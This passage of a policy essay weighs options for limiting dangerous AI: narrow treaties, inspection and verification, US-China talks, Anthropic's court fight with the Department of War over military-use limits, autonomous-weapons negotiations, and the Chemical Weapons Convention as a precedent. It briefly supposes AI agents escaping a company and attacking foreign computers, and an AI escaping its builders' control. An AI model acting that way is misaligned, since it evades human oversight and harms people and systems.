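This objection is strong against MIRI's draft treaty, which could last for decades. It is weaker against a treaty that affects only a few very large training runs, because hospitals could keep using existing models. They would lose any benefits of newer models, but people seldom campaign as hard for a product they have never used.

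### His narrow agreements

Koonin looks for agreements that would be cheap to keep. He has three candidates:

- AI systems that design or improve chemical or biological weapons
- AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders direct their nuclear forces
- lethal weapons that act without meaningful human control

He thinks the harm in each case is severe and the beneficial uses are few, so both democracies and some authoritarian states might want a ban. His models are international screening of DNA orders and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which he calls imperfect and partly violated but "not nothing".

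Research on arms control gives him some support. According to CNAS (2022), a US think tank, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof found that a weapons ban is more likely to work if it is narrow and clear about what it forbids, and that countries resist giving up weapons of proven military value. Chang, in *Taming the Terminator*, also thinks that comprehensive regulation of AI weapons faces large geopolitical obstacles but that targeted measures are possible.

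The proposals differ considerably in how promising they are. The ban on weapon design has the clearest public appeal, but its boundary is less clear than Koonin suggests. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers took a drug-discovery model that normally helped chemists avoid toxic compounds and instructed it to look for them instead. The researchers found 40,000 potential toxins, including the nerve agent VX. A treaty could forbid this use of the model, but banning the model itself would also hamper drug research.

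Koonin's own verification problem also applies here. If inspectors can't tell training a dangerous model from forecasting the weather, they will struggle to catch someone asking a model for a nerve agent. DNA screening works differently because it happens when the attacker needs a physical product from someone else. A narrow ban should therefore be easiest to enforce where the harmful use requires a material or service that others can monitor.

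Attacks on nuclear command systems have no civilian purpose, and both superpowers would be in danger if one mistook an intrusion for the start of a nuclear strike. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that agreement covered only each country's own weapons. A promise not to attack the other's command systems would probably be harder to obtain, because each country would give up a possible military advantage.

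The ban on autonomous lethal weapons currently looks least likely. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, President Trump vows in his 2025 security strategy that America will dominate such weapons.

None of Koonin's three candidate agreements would stop a laboratory from building an AI that escapes its control. People who fear that outcome most will see the agreements as useful but irrelevant to their main concern.

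Koonin wants the government to help manage the remaining risks rather than leave them to the market. He wants frontier laboratories in the United States to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to share them confidentially with a government body. That body would supervise the laboratories continuously, as examiners do banks, and could demand fixes before a problem became public. He also wants the state to protect critical infrastructure from AI attacks, maintain the country's lead in AI and pay for interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model. He expects the market to underfund this research because its findings are a public good. If the research succeeds, outsiders may find it easier to verify what a model can do.

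Philip Zelikow, Eric Schmidt and their colleagues emphasise defence even more in another Hoover paper. They call past arms control "not a very good template for this problem" and propose that a coalition of countries work with companies to assess threats and develop countermeasures.

### Would rivals sign and cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, think China would gladly sign a broad treaty because it intends to cheat. They expect American courts and agencies to make American companies obey, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They also say China is behind in models and chips, so it would gain from slowing everyone else down while it tried to speed up. They conclude that the United States should instead deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and skilled staff.

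Dodge and Hochberg consider meaningful verification "almost impossible" against an adversary, because the same model can write a legal brief and then draft a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could count. According to a footnote in the article, the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it. The argument may still be right, but its details need careful checking.

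The phishing example is a good objection to rules about how people use a model, but a weaker one to limits on training, which concern chips and data centres. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also requires someone to track those chips, including ones already sold, and they admit that current controls have serious gaps. In one review of more than 50 public tender documents, at least 11 Chinese entities had sought access to restricted American chips through cloud services. Both the policy of denial and the treaty fail if governments can't track the chips, and tracking them would give inspectors a starting point.

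The historical evidence is also mixed. Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles, and the other parties knew but lacked the will to act. Better inspection would not have helped, so the lesson is more about penalties than verification.

Supporters of a treaty reply that it would rely on verification, not on trusting China. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* compares the proposed checks to the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START) between Washington and Moscow, which allowed each side to verify that the other was dismantling weapons. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists the methods as on-site inspections, satellite monitoring and exchanges of data. The START record is strong evidence that enemies can agree to check each other. It also shows that either side can stop, as Russia did with inspections in 2023. Shutting out inspectors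 at least warns the other side that something has changed, unlike a secret violation.

Rivals may still disagree about how much checking is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to support a full ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* notes that the talks failed, though not only over inspections, and that the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

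The article predicts the same difficulty with AI, perhaps a worse one. Inspectors who see more of a data centre also learn more of its owner's secrets, and better AI tools help them infer things they were not meant to know. If the owner hides more, the other side has more reason to suspect cheating. This is a drawback of the reply to Dodge and Hochberg, since the checks that make an agreement credible also make it less attractive to sign.

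*Proving the Negative* considers a more limited agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but could still train what they liked. Each side would get warning of what the other was building. The leading country might refuse even that if it expected its lead to become permanent.

In an interview with Shapira, in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI calls a treaty a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it by a two-thirds majority. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) describe arms control as the exception when nations compete over weapons, but they find numerous cases in which agreements without legal force, or even unspoken cooperation, succeeded. A non-binding agreement would not need the Senate's approval, but the next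 president could easily drop it.

### How far diplomacy has come

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. After the summit between Trump and Xi later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November, and a channel for the two countries to contact each other about AI incidents.

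The name of the US-China superintelligence dialogue is misleading, because Trump and his officials use "superintelligence" for AI in general. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two presidents agreed on the term. Nobody has proposed using the dialogue for a ban like MIRI's. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

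Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, when they reached the unwritten understanding about human control of military decisions. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said the presidents had agreed that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", while the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had called for the countries to work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Neither government appears to have announced a separate formal session of the dialogue by the end of the month.

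The incident channel is the most concrete result so far. If another group of agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, Washington could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. That might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it does not limit what either country builds. According to VOA, Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and called the technology "almost completely good". He does not sound as if he believes that superintelligence would kill its builder, and MIRI's treaty depends on that belief.

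The United Nations has produced discussion and advice on AI but no limits. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can bind a state. When Amodei and Altman warned the Security Council about AI's dangers in September 2026, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected any centralised international control. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* reports that 20 countries and the EU then signed a call to keep AI under human control, possibly through a global oversight body, but the United States, China and India did not.

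The UN's work on cyber security is a discouraging precedent. Its experts first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms, such as not attacking critical infrastructure. AI could change radically over a similar period.

Countries without frontier laboratories have some leverage. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that India, Japan, Brazil, the EU states and others admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies submit to independent audits and testing before release. LaForge and Orr want these countries to agree on a common programme before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. The market condition could influence a company that sells its models abroad, but not an army that builds its own, and it would be hard to apply to an open-weight model.

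Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress on AI governance may become politically possible only in a crisis. Harris also expects a crisis, in which an AI incident kills many people and drives Trump and Xi to negotiate directly. He warns that the technology to confirm a Chinese slowdown with confidence does not yet exist. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are not sure that the benefits of slowing AI would outweigh the drawbacks, but they want the United States to develop such technology faster now so that governments that distrust each other can make a deal if they need one. They also want the United States to extend its lead over China, partly to gain leverage in any talks.

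## Whether owners and suppliers can limit military use

Until governments agree on rules for military AI, the companies that supply an army may be the only outsiders able to refuse its requests. Supporters of markets should welcome this, because they rely on owners to decide how others may use their property. But military use is also the hardest case for their approach, because the customer is a state, which makes and enforces the law that protects the owner.

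Three mechanisms affect how much a supplier's refusal is worth:

- A supplier can sell on conditions and stop serving a customer who breaks them.
- A state can compel a company to supply it, or exclude the company from public contracts.
- Legal immunities keep most harm done in war out of the civil courts, so neither the army nor its supplier has to pay for it.

Contract terms work only if the supplier can notice a breach. A developer can often tell when a commercial customer is using its model to write scam emails, but an army runs models on classified networks that the developer can't inspect.

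The US government's power to compel companies comes mainly from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require them to accept government orders and fill them ahead of others. It is unclear whether the president could also use the act to make a developer drop conditions on how the army uses a model. Excluding a company from contracts is legally simpler, since no supplier has a right to a government's business.

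### Who pays for a mistake in war

In July 1988 the US warship Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship used Aegis, a highly automated combat system. Victims' families sued the US government and companies that helped build Aegis, but a federal appeals court rejected both claims in 1992. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for negligence, excludes combat activities in wartime, and the court gave the companies the same protection. The makers of Aegis paid the families nothing, though the United States later paid them $61.8 million under a settlement with Iran.

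American suppliers have another defence under *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court case about a Marine pilot who drowned because he couldn't open his helicopter's escape hatch. The maker of defective military equipment escapes liability if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker warned of any dangers it knew about and the government did not. An AI developer might struggle to use this defence, because nobody can write precise specifications for everything a language model will do.

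These protections have limits. In 2024 a jury ordered the contractor CACI to pay $42 million to three Iraqis over its part in their abuse at Abu Ghraib prison, and the company appealed. Soldiers can also face prosecution for war crimes. But victims in another country can rarely sue the army that harmed them, because the International Court of Justice confirmed in 2012 that states are immune in each other's courts even for wartime atrocities. The damages and insurance premiums that would make a civilian developer careful therefore have little effect on military sales.

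### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic couldn't check whether the department followed these limits, because it couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do. It also couldn't alter a deployed model or shut it down.

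In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not be enough. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

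The department's main argument was about who should decide. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, his spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in either of the refused uses: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the department, arguing that an army can't plan around a vital supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses.

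This argument is strong because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a general does not want to discover a contract restriction in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that the department could call in real time to ask for an exception. But the argument is much weaker against a supplier that declines to sell for certain purposes than against one that could switch off a model during a battle, which Anthropic could not do.

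### Blacklisting and two court rulings

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because one implied that the company was a danger to national security and the other that national security depended on it.

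Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. He formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei revised contract wording and told him "we are very close here".

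Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws.

| | District court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on defence procurement | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
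| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising the government, and had denied the company due process. She had temporarily blocked the measures in March, writing that the department "could just stop using Claude", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reported. Michael called the March decision "a disgrace".

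The government's conduct weakened its claim that it feared sabotage. In April, it was still in talks with Anthropic about the use of the company's Mythos model. Its lawyers also told Lin that the designation she was reviewing would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, by the law firm Wiley.

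The judges in Washington gave the department more deference. In April they refused to suspend the designation, weighing financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the department obtains AI during a war. In September the majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that Anthropic's motive didn't matter (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

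The majority's reading could affect other developers, because nearly all of them train their models to refuse some requests. In a court filing described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former national security officials argue that no company can keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a designation. They probably overstate the ruling a little, since the department must also find that excluding the supplier is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But if judges rarely question those findings, the requirement gives suppliers little protection.

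On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. There was no sign of a decision by the end of November, so only one of the two designations remained in force.

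### What rival suppliers accepted

Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not restore its limits on military use, because both of Lin's rulings left the department free to choose another supplier. Hegseth had told Anthropic he had many to choose from. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly already accepted the "all lawful use" standard, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the ban.

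According to OpenAI's published account of that agreement, the department may use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department writes its own policy, so it can largely decide what this term forbids. OpenAI kept a practical advantage that Anthropic lacked, because it runs the models on cloud servers with its own safety filters. Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater" in a message to his staff, though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge. After public criticism, OpenAI added an explicit term against domestic surveillance of Americans, so the criticism seems to have secured part of what Anthropic had asked for.

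An army needs only one willing supplier. Suppose five developers have a good enough model, and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of refusing a particular use. The chance that all five refuse is 0.5^5, or about 3 per cent. Even if each had a 90 per cent chance of refusing, the army would still have a 41 per cent chance of finding a supplier. It could also download an open-weight model without asking its developer.

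### Was it the market that failed?

Defenders of markets can reply that the government, not the market, removed the restraint. Anthropic used its property rights as they recommend, and the government punished it. Some sceptics of AI regulation supported Anthropic in court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from the Cato Institute and Dean Ball.

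Much of this reply is true. A supplier that turns down a government's terms would normally lose only the contract, which in this case was worth at most $200 million. Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence that blacklisting could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in cancelled contracts. A smaller company might not survive such a loss, and any company watching would have a strong reason to accept the department's terms.

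However, the reply doesn't show that ownership can limit armies. If the department had simply replaced Anthropic with OpenAI, it would have violated nobody's rights and still escaped Anthropic's restrictions. Competition, which usually protects buyers from bad terms, here let the army avoid cautious ones. Anthropic could keep its own model out of two uses, but it could not stop the army from using another company's model for them.

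Weakening the state, as a market supporter might propose, would help suppliers refuse military use, but every country with an army would still have a government that can bargain with companies, pass laws and keep secrets. The dispute also took place in a country where a company can sue the defence ministry and win. A Chinese or Russian developer would have much less chance of refusing its government.

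### Ten years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons, one of the two uses Anthropic refused, for more than a decade. These weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. The person who activates one may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). A drone that a pilot steers and fires remotely is not autonomous in this sense, and an autonomous weapon doesn't have to use AI.

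The existing laws of war apply to these weapons. An attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. The International Committee of the Red Cross doubts that armies can reliably follow these rules with weapons whose effects are hard to predict, and wants a treaty to ban unpredictable systems and those that target people.

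The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. Before the review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding. Brazil, Austria and five other countries then proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

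The conference ended past four in the morning on 21 November, after delegates had argued for hours over a few words. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that diplomats blamed Russian objections about procedure for the earlier cancellation of some formal sessions. The members agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument, and the experts will recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Both reactions are understandable, since the members have moved from discussing an instrument to drafting one, but the major opponents have not promised to accept any limit.

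The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes show how isolated those opponents are. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with the United States in favour. A year later the United States voted against a similar resolution. In October 2026 a committee of the Assembly approved another, which called for negotiations on an instrument and had the support of 163 states. None of these resolutions is binding, and even wide support has little effect on the battlefield if it doesn't include the countries that make the weapons.

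Supporters could negotiate a treaty without the holdouts. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks under the same convention had disappointed them. The mine treaty changed the conduct of many armies and made the weapon much less acceptable, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. Small countries may find it hard to renounce a useful weapon when a dangerous neighbour keeps it.

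### Summits that lost their largest signatories

Governments have also tried to agree on non-binding principles at a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain. These should be easier to accept than a treaty, but support from the largest military powers has declined.

| Summit | What governments endorsed | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | A general call for responsible use, with about 60 countries in support | Signed | Signed |
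| Seoul, September 2024 | A more detailed "blueprint for action", with about 60 countries in support | Signed | Refused |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | A list of 20 principles, signed by 35 of the 85 countries present | Refused | Refused |

The documents became more specific over these three years, which may partly explain the refusals. A change of government in Washington probably mattered too. Either way, the summits are poor evidence that voluntary principles lead to firmer ones. The principles may still help countries that want to use AI carefully by giving their officers and lawyers shared expectations.

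### When the buyer sets the standard

A government can also limit its own armed forces through procurement standards, the conditions that a weapon or model must meet before the forces may buy or use it. These standards apply to every supplier, so they avoid the main weakness of Anthropic's position, which is that the armed forces can switch to another company.

Such standards already exist. A Pentagon directive revised in 2023 requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need. Countries that have joined a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions must check whether any new weapon would break international law. The Pentagon also assesses the AI models it buys. Its officials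 spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a top-secret clearance, and they and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before approving it for operations.

These checks are well suited to catching a model that is insecure or fails at its task, because the army suffers if its equipment doesn't work. They are less reliable at limiting what the army wants to do. "Appropriate" human judgment can mean a lot or very little, and the department that must obey the directive also interprets it.

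Procurement is the fastest of these methods, both for imposing limits on military use and for removing them. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth instructed officials to put "any lawful use" into every department contract for AI services. This is also a procurement standard, but it stops suppliers from adding their own limits. He imposed it with one memorandum, whereas the Geneva talks took more than ten years to produce a mandate for drafting.

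A legislature could make a standard more durable by writing it into law. If Congress required a human decision before any AI-guided attack on people, for example, no secretary could remove the rule by memorandum, and suppliers would not have to fight for it in each contract. Courts might hesitate to enforce the law during a war, as the appeals court did when it declined to protect Anthropic, but officials would still have to break the law or get it repealed.

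In a country whose legislature wants the limit, this would restrict military use more effectively than a supplier's contract terms would, or than the Geneva talks have so far. But it would not restrict foreign armies, so a legislature that wants to ban an effective weapon would still face the arms-race problem.

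## What the inspected ban on chemical weapons achieved

Armies faced the same arms-race problem with poison gas, which killed about 90,000 people in the First World War. Governments first promised not to use it, and about seventy years later they agreed to give it up entirely and let inspectors check that they had.

### A ban on use alone

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. It does not ban making or storing them, and it provides for no inspections. Many countries joined on condition that they could retaliate in kind, so they promised only not to use these weapons first, and they legally continued to build stocks.

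Fear of retaliation probably did more than the Geneva Protocol to restrain the major powers in the Second World War. Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all held large stocks of chemical weapons but did not use them on Europe's battlefields. Countries that could not retaliate had less protection. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had joined the Protocol. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China, and some of its abandoned munitions are still there. Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026), from Chinese state media, says Japan has missed four deadlines for destroying them.

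Iraq attacked Iran with mustard gas and nerve agents in the 1980s, and in 1988 it used chemical weapons to kill thousands of its own Kurdish citizens at Halabja. United Nations experts had already confirmed chemical attacks on Iranians by 1984, but the Security Council imposed no sanctions for them, and Iraq faced few other consequences.

### How the treaty works

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 29 April 1997, bans the development, production, storage, transfer and use of chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections.

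Under the ban's general-purpose criterion, toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them count as weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose and has types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine and protection against gas. A waterworks can therefore legally hold chlorine that would be a chemical weapon if someone put it in a bomb.

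The criterion also covers poisons that are not on the treaty's lists. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, an unlisted toxin first found in a frog. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity is a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory. The same would apply to a molecule that an AI model designed.

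Inspectors can't see intentions, so the treaty also has three lists, called schedules, which they use to decide where to look. Members declare their relevant plants each year, and inspectors visit some of the plants to check the declarations.

| Category | Examples | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: very few peaceful uses | Sarin, VX, ricin | A country may hold one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
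| Schedule 2: some peaceful uses, seldom in large amounts | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Inspections of larger users and producers, at 48 hours' notice, for up to 96 hours |
| Schedule 3: produced in bulk | Phosgene, used in plastics and as a gas in the First World War | Inspections of larger producers, at 120 hours' notice, for up to 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals produced in bulk | Methanol, acetone | As for Schedule 3 |

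The fourth category matters because a plant that makes harmless chemicals may have equipment that could make dangerous ones. But no country has to accept more than 20 routine inspections a year in the last two categories combined, however many such plants it has.

If one member suspects another, it can demand a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. The accused member gets as little as 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country. The treaty gives it no right to refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council (31 of 41 members) can stop the inspection. The accused member can still protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment or limiting which rooms the inspectors enter. The United States weakened this provision with a 1998 law that lets its president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

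The treaty also gives countries a commercial reason to join. Members may not trade Schedule 1 chemicals or, since 2000, Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. Members exporting Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members must obtain a certificate stating how the buyer will use them. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) mentions another benefit of membership, the OPCW's help with peaceful chemistry.

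### Why chemical companies accepted inspectors

Most large chemical companies supported the treaty, even though it would open their factories to foreign inspectors. They earned almost nothing from chemical weapons, but in the 1980s investigators traced supplies for Iraqi and Libyan weapons to Western firms, which embarrassed the whole industry. The companies also expected governments to agree on a treaty and wanted one that engineers would find workable. They advised the negotiators, allowed trial inspections of their plants, and publicly backed a ban at a conference in Canberra in 1989.

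The treaty's trade restrictions gave chemical companies another reason to accept inspections. When the US Senate hesitated in 1997, the American chemical industry warned that staying out could cost it $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect. Accepting inspections didn't put any company at much of a disadvantage, because its main competitors faced the same ones.

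Protecting trade secrets was the hardest problem. The treaty includes an annex on confidentiality, and OPCW staff must keep what they learn secret even after they leave the organisation. Company and government escorts accompany the inspectors. Inspectors can analyse samples with software in a "blinded" mode, which compares each sample with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty and hides everything else. This lets a company show that its product contains no nerve agent without revealing the recipe. Industry also has some political weight in the OPCW, because the size of a country's chemical industry helps determine whether it sits on the Executive Council, according to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*.

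### What happened to the stockpiles

The treaty has 193 members. The only UN members outside it are Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. The last declared munition, a sarin rocket in Kentucky, was destroyed on 7 July 2023, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. OPCW inspectors verified the destruction.

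Destroying the weapons took much longer than planned. The original deadline was 2007, but after 11 years members had destroyed only a little over a third of the total, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The United States and Russia, which held more than nine-tenths of the total, also missed an extended deadline of 2012. Members dealt with the production plants faster. By about 2008 they had shut down all 65, of which 61 had been destroyed or converted to peaceful use.

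The treaty did not cause all of this. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, and the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1990 to stop production and make deep cuts. Gas had become less useful to them because modern troops have masks and protective suits, and because both countries had nuclear weapons. The treaty's influence is clearer in India, which had denied having chemical weapons but declared about 1,000 tonnes in 1997 and destroyed them under inspection.

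Emery-Xu and colleagues claimed that major powers have never accepted verified limits on a powerful weapon they could not replace. The history of chemical weapons largely fits this claim. Syria, the worst violator of the ban, had no nuclear weapons and was fighting people without gas masks, so gas was still useful to it. Three of the four countries outside the treaty have dangerous neighbours or rivals.

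Inspections of industry are harder to judge. By 2013 members had declared 5,382 industrial sites, and the OPCW had carried out about 2,400 industry inspections. It has since aimed for roughly 240 a year. At that rate, visiting that many sites once would take more than 20 years, although inspectors return more often to plants that handle riskier chemicals. No routine inspection is publicly known to have exposed a secret weapons programme at a commercial plant. Inspections may have deterred companies and governments from trying, or those who cheated may have done so elsewhere.

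### Syria kept some back

Syria joined the ban in 2013 to avoid American air strikes. A sarin attack on Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus, had killed more than 1,000 people that August, and the United States and Russia then pressed President Bashar al-Assad to surrender his arsenal (The National, *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog*, 2026). He declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships had taken them out of the country by June 2014. Assad could no longer use those chemicals, a considerable achievement during a civil war. But he had not declared everything, and his forces went on using sarin and chlorine.

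The inspectors found traces of undeclared agents in samples, and Syria's explanations kept changing. In December 2023, the OPCW's staff still believed the declaration could not be called "accurate and complete", according to the United Nations' *Security Council, in Briefing, Told 'Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies' Persist*. They knew that Assad was hiding something but couldn't find it without his cooperation.

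Establishing who had carried out the attacks was also difficult. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for several, but Russia vetoed the team's renewal in 2017. OPCW members then voted to let their own staff identify the attackers in Syria. In 2020 the staff found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on the village of Latamenah in 2017. In April 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Russia and China voted against. No member had received this penalty before, according to the Associated Press article *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

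Syria gassed civilians, and losing its vote in the OPCW was a very light penalty. The United States also punished Syria outside the OPCW, firing missiles at an air base there in April 2017 and striking again with Britain and France a year later. Chemical attacks continued after the first strike. In 2023, ten years after Syria joined the OPCW, members urged each other to stop sending it chemicals and equipment it could use for weapons.

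The hidden weapons came to light only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. He had declared 26 sites, and the OPCW now suspects that more than 100 others were involved. In May 2026 the new government reported finding 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions, some like those used at Ghouta (Karabacak and Demir, *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found*, 2026). Syria regained its voting rights in July. In August it destroyed 42 bombs, its first such destruction since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026).

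Even a cooperative government can lose evidence. In January 2026, inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 cylinders that might have been chemical weapons. The OPCW had asked Syria to keep the cylinders where they were, according to the director-general's March statement, but they were gone. Officials said a local scrapyard had destroyed them. At that point, the inspectors had settled only 7 of 26 open questions about Syria's declarations.

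An inspection system needs funding from its members long after the crisis that created it, and money is now the OPCW's most immediate problem. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reports that the organisation lacked a quarter of its $91 million annual budget in November, largely because the United States had not paid its full share. The OPCW planned to pause operations in December, including trips to Syria.

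### Novichok and the inspection nobody requests

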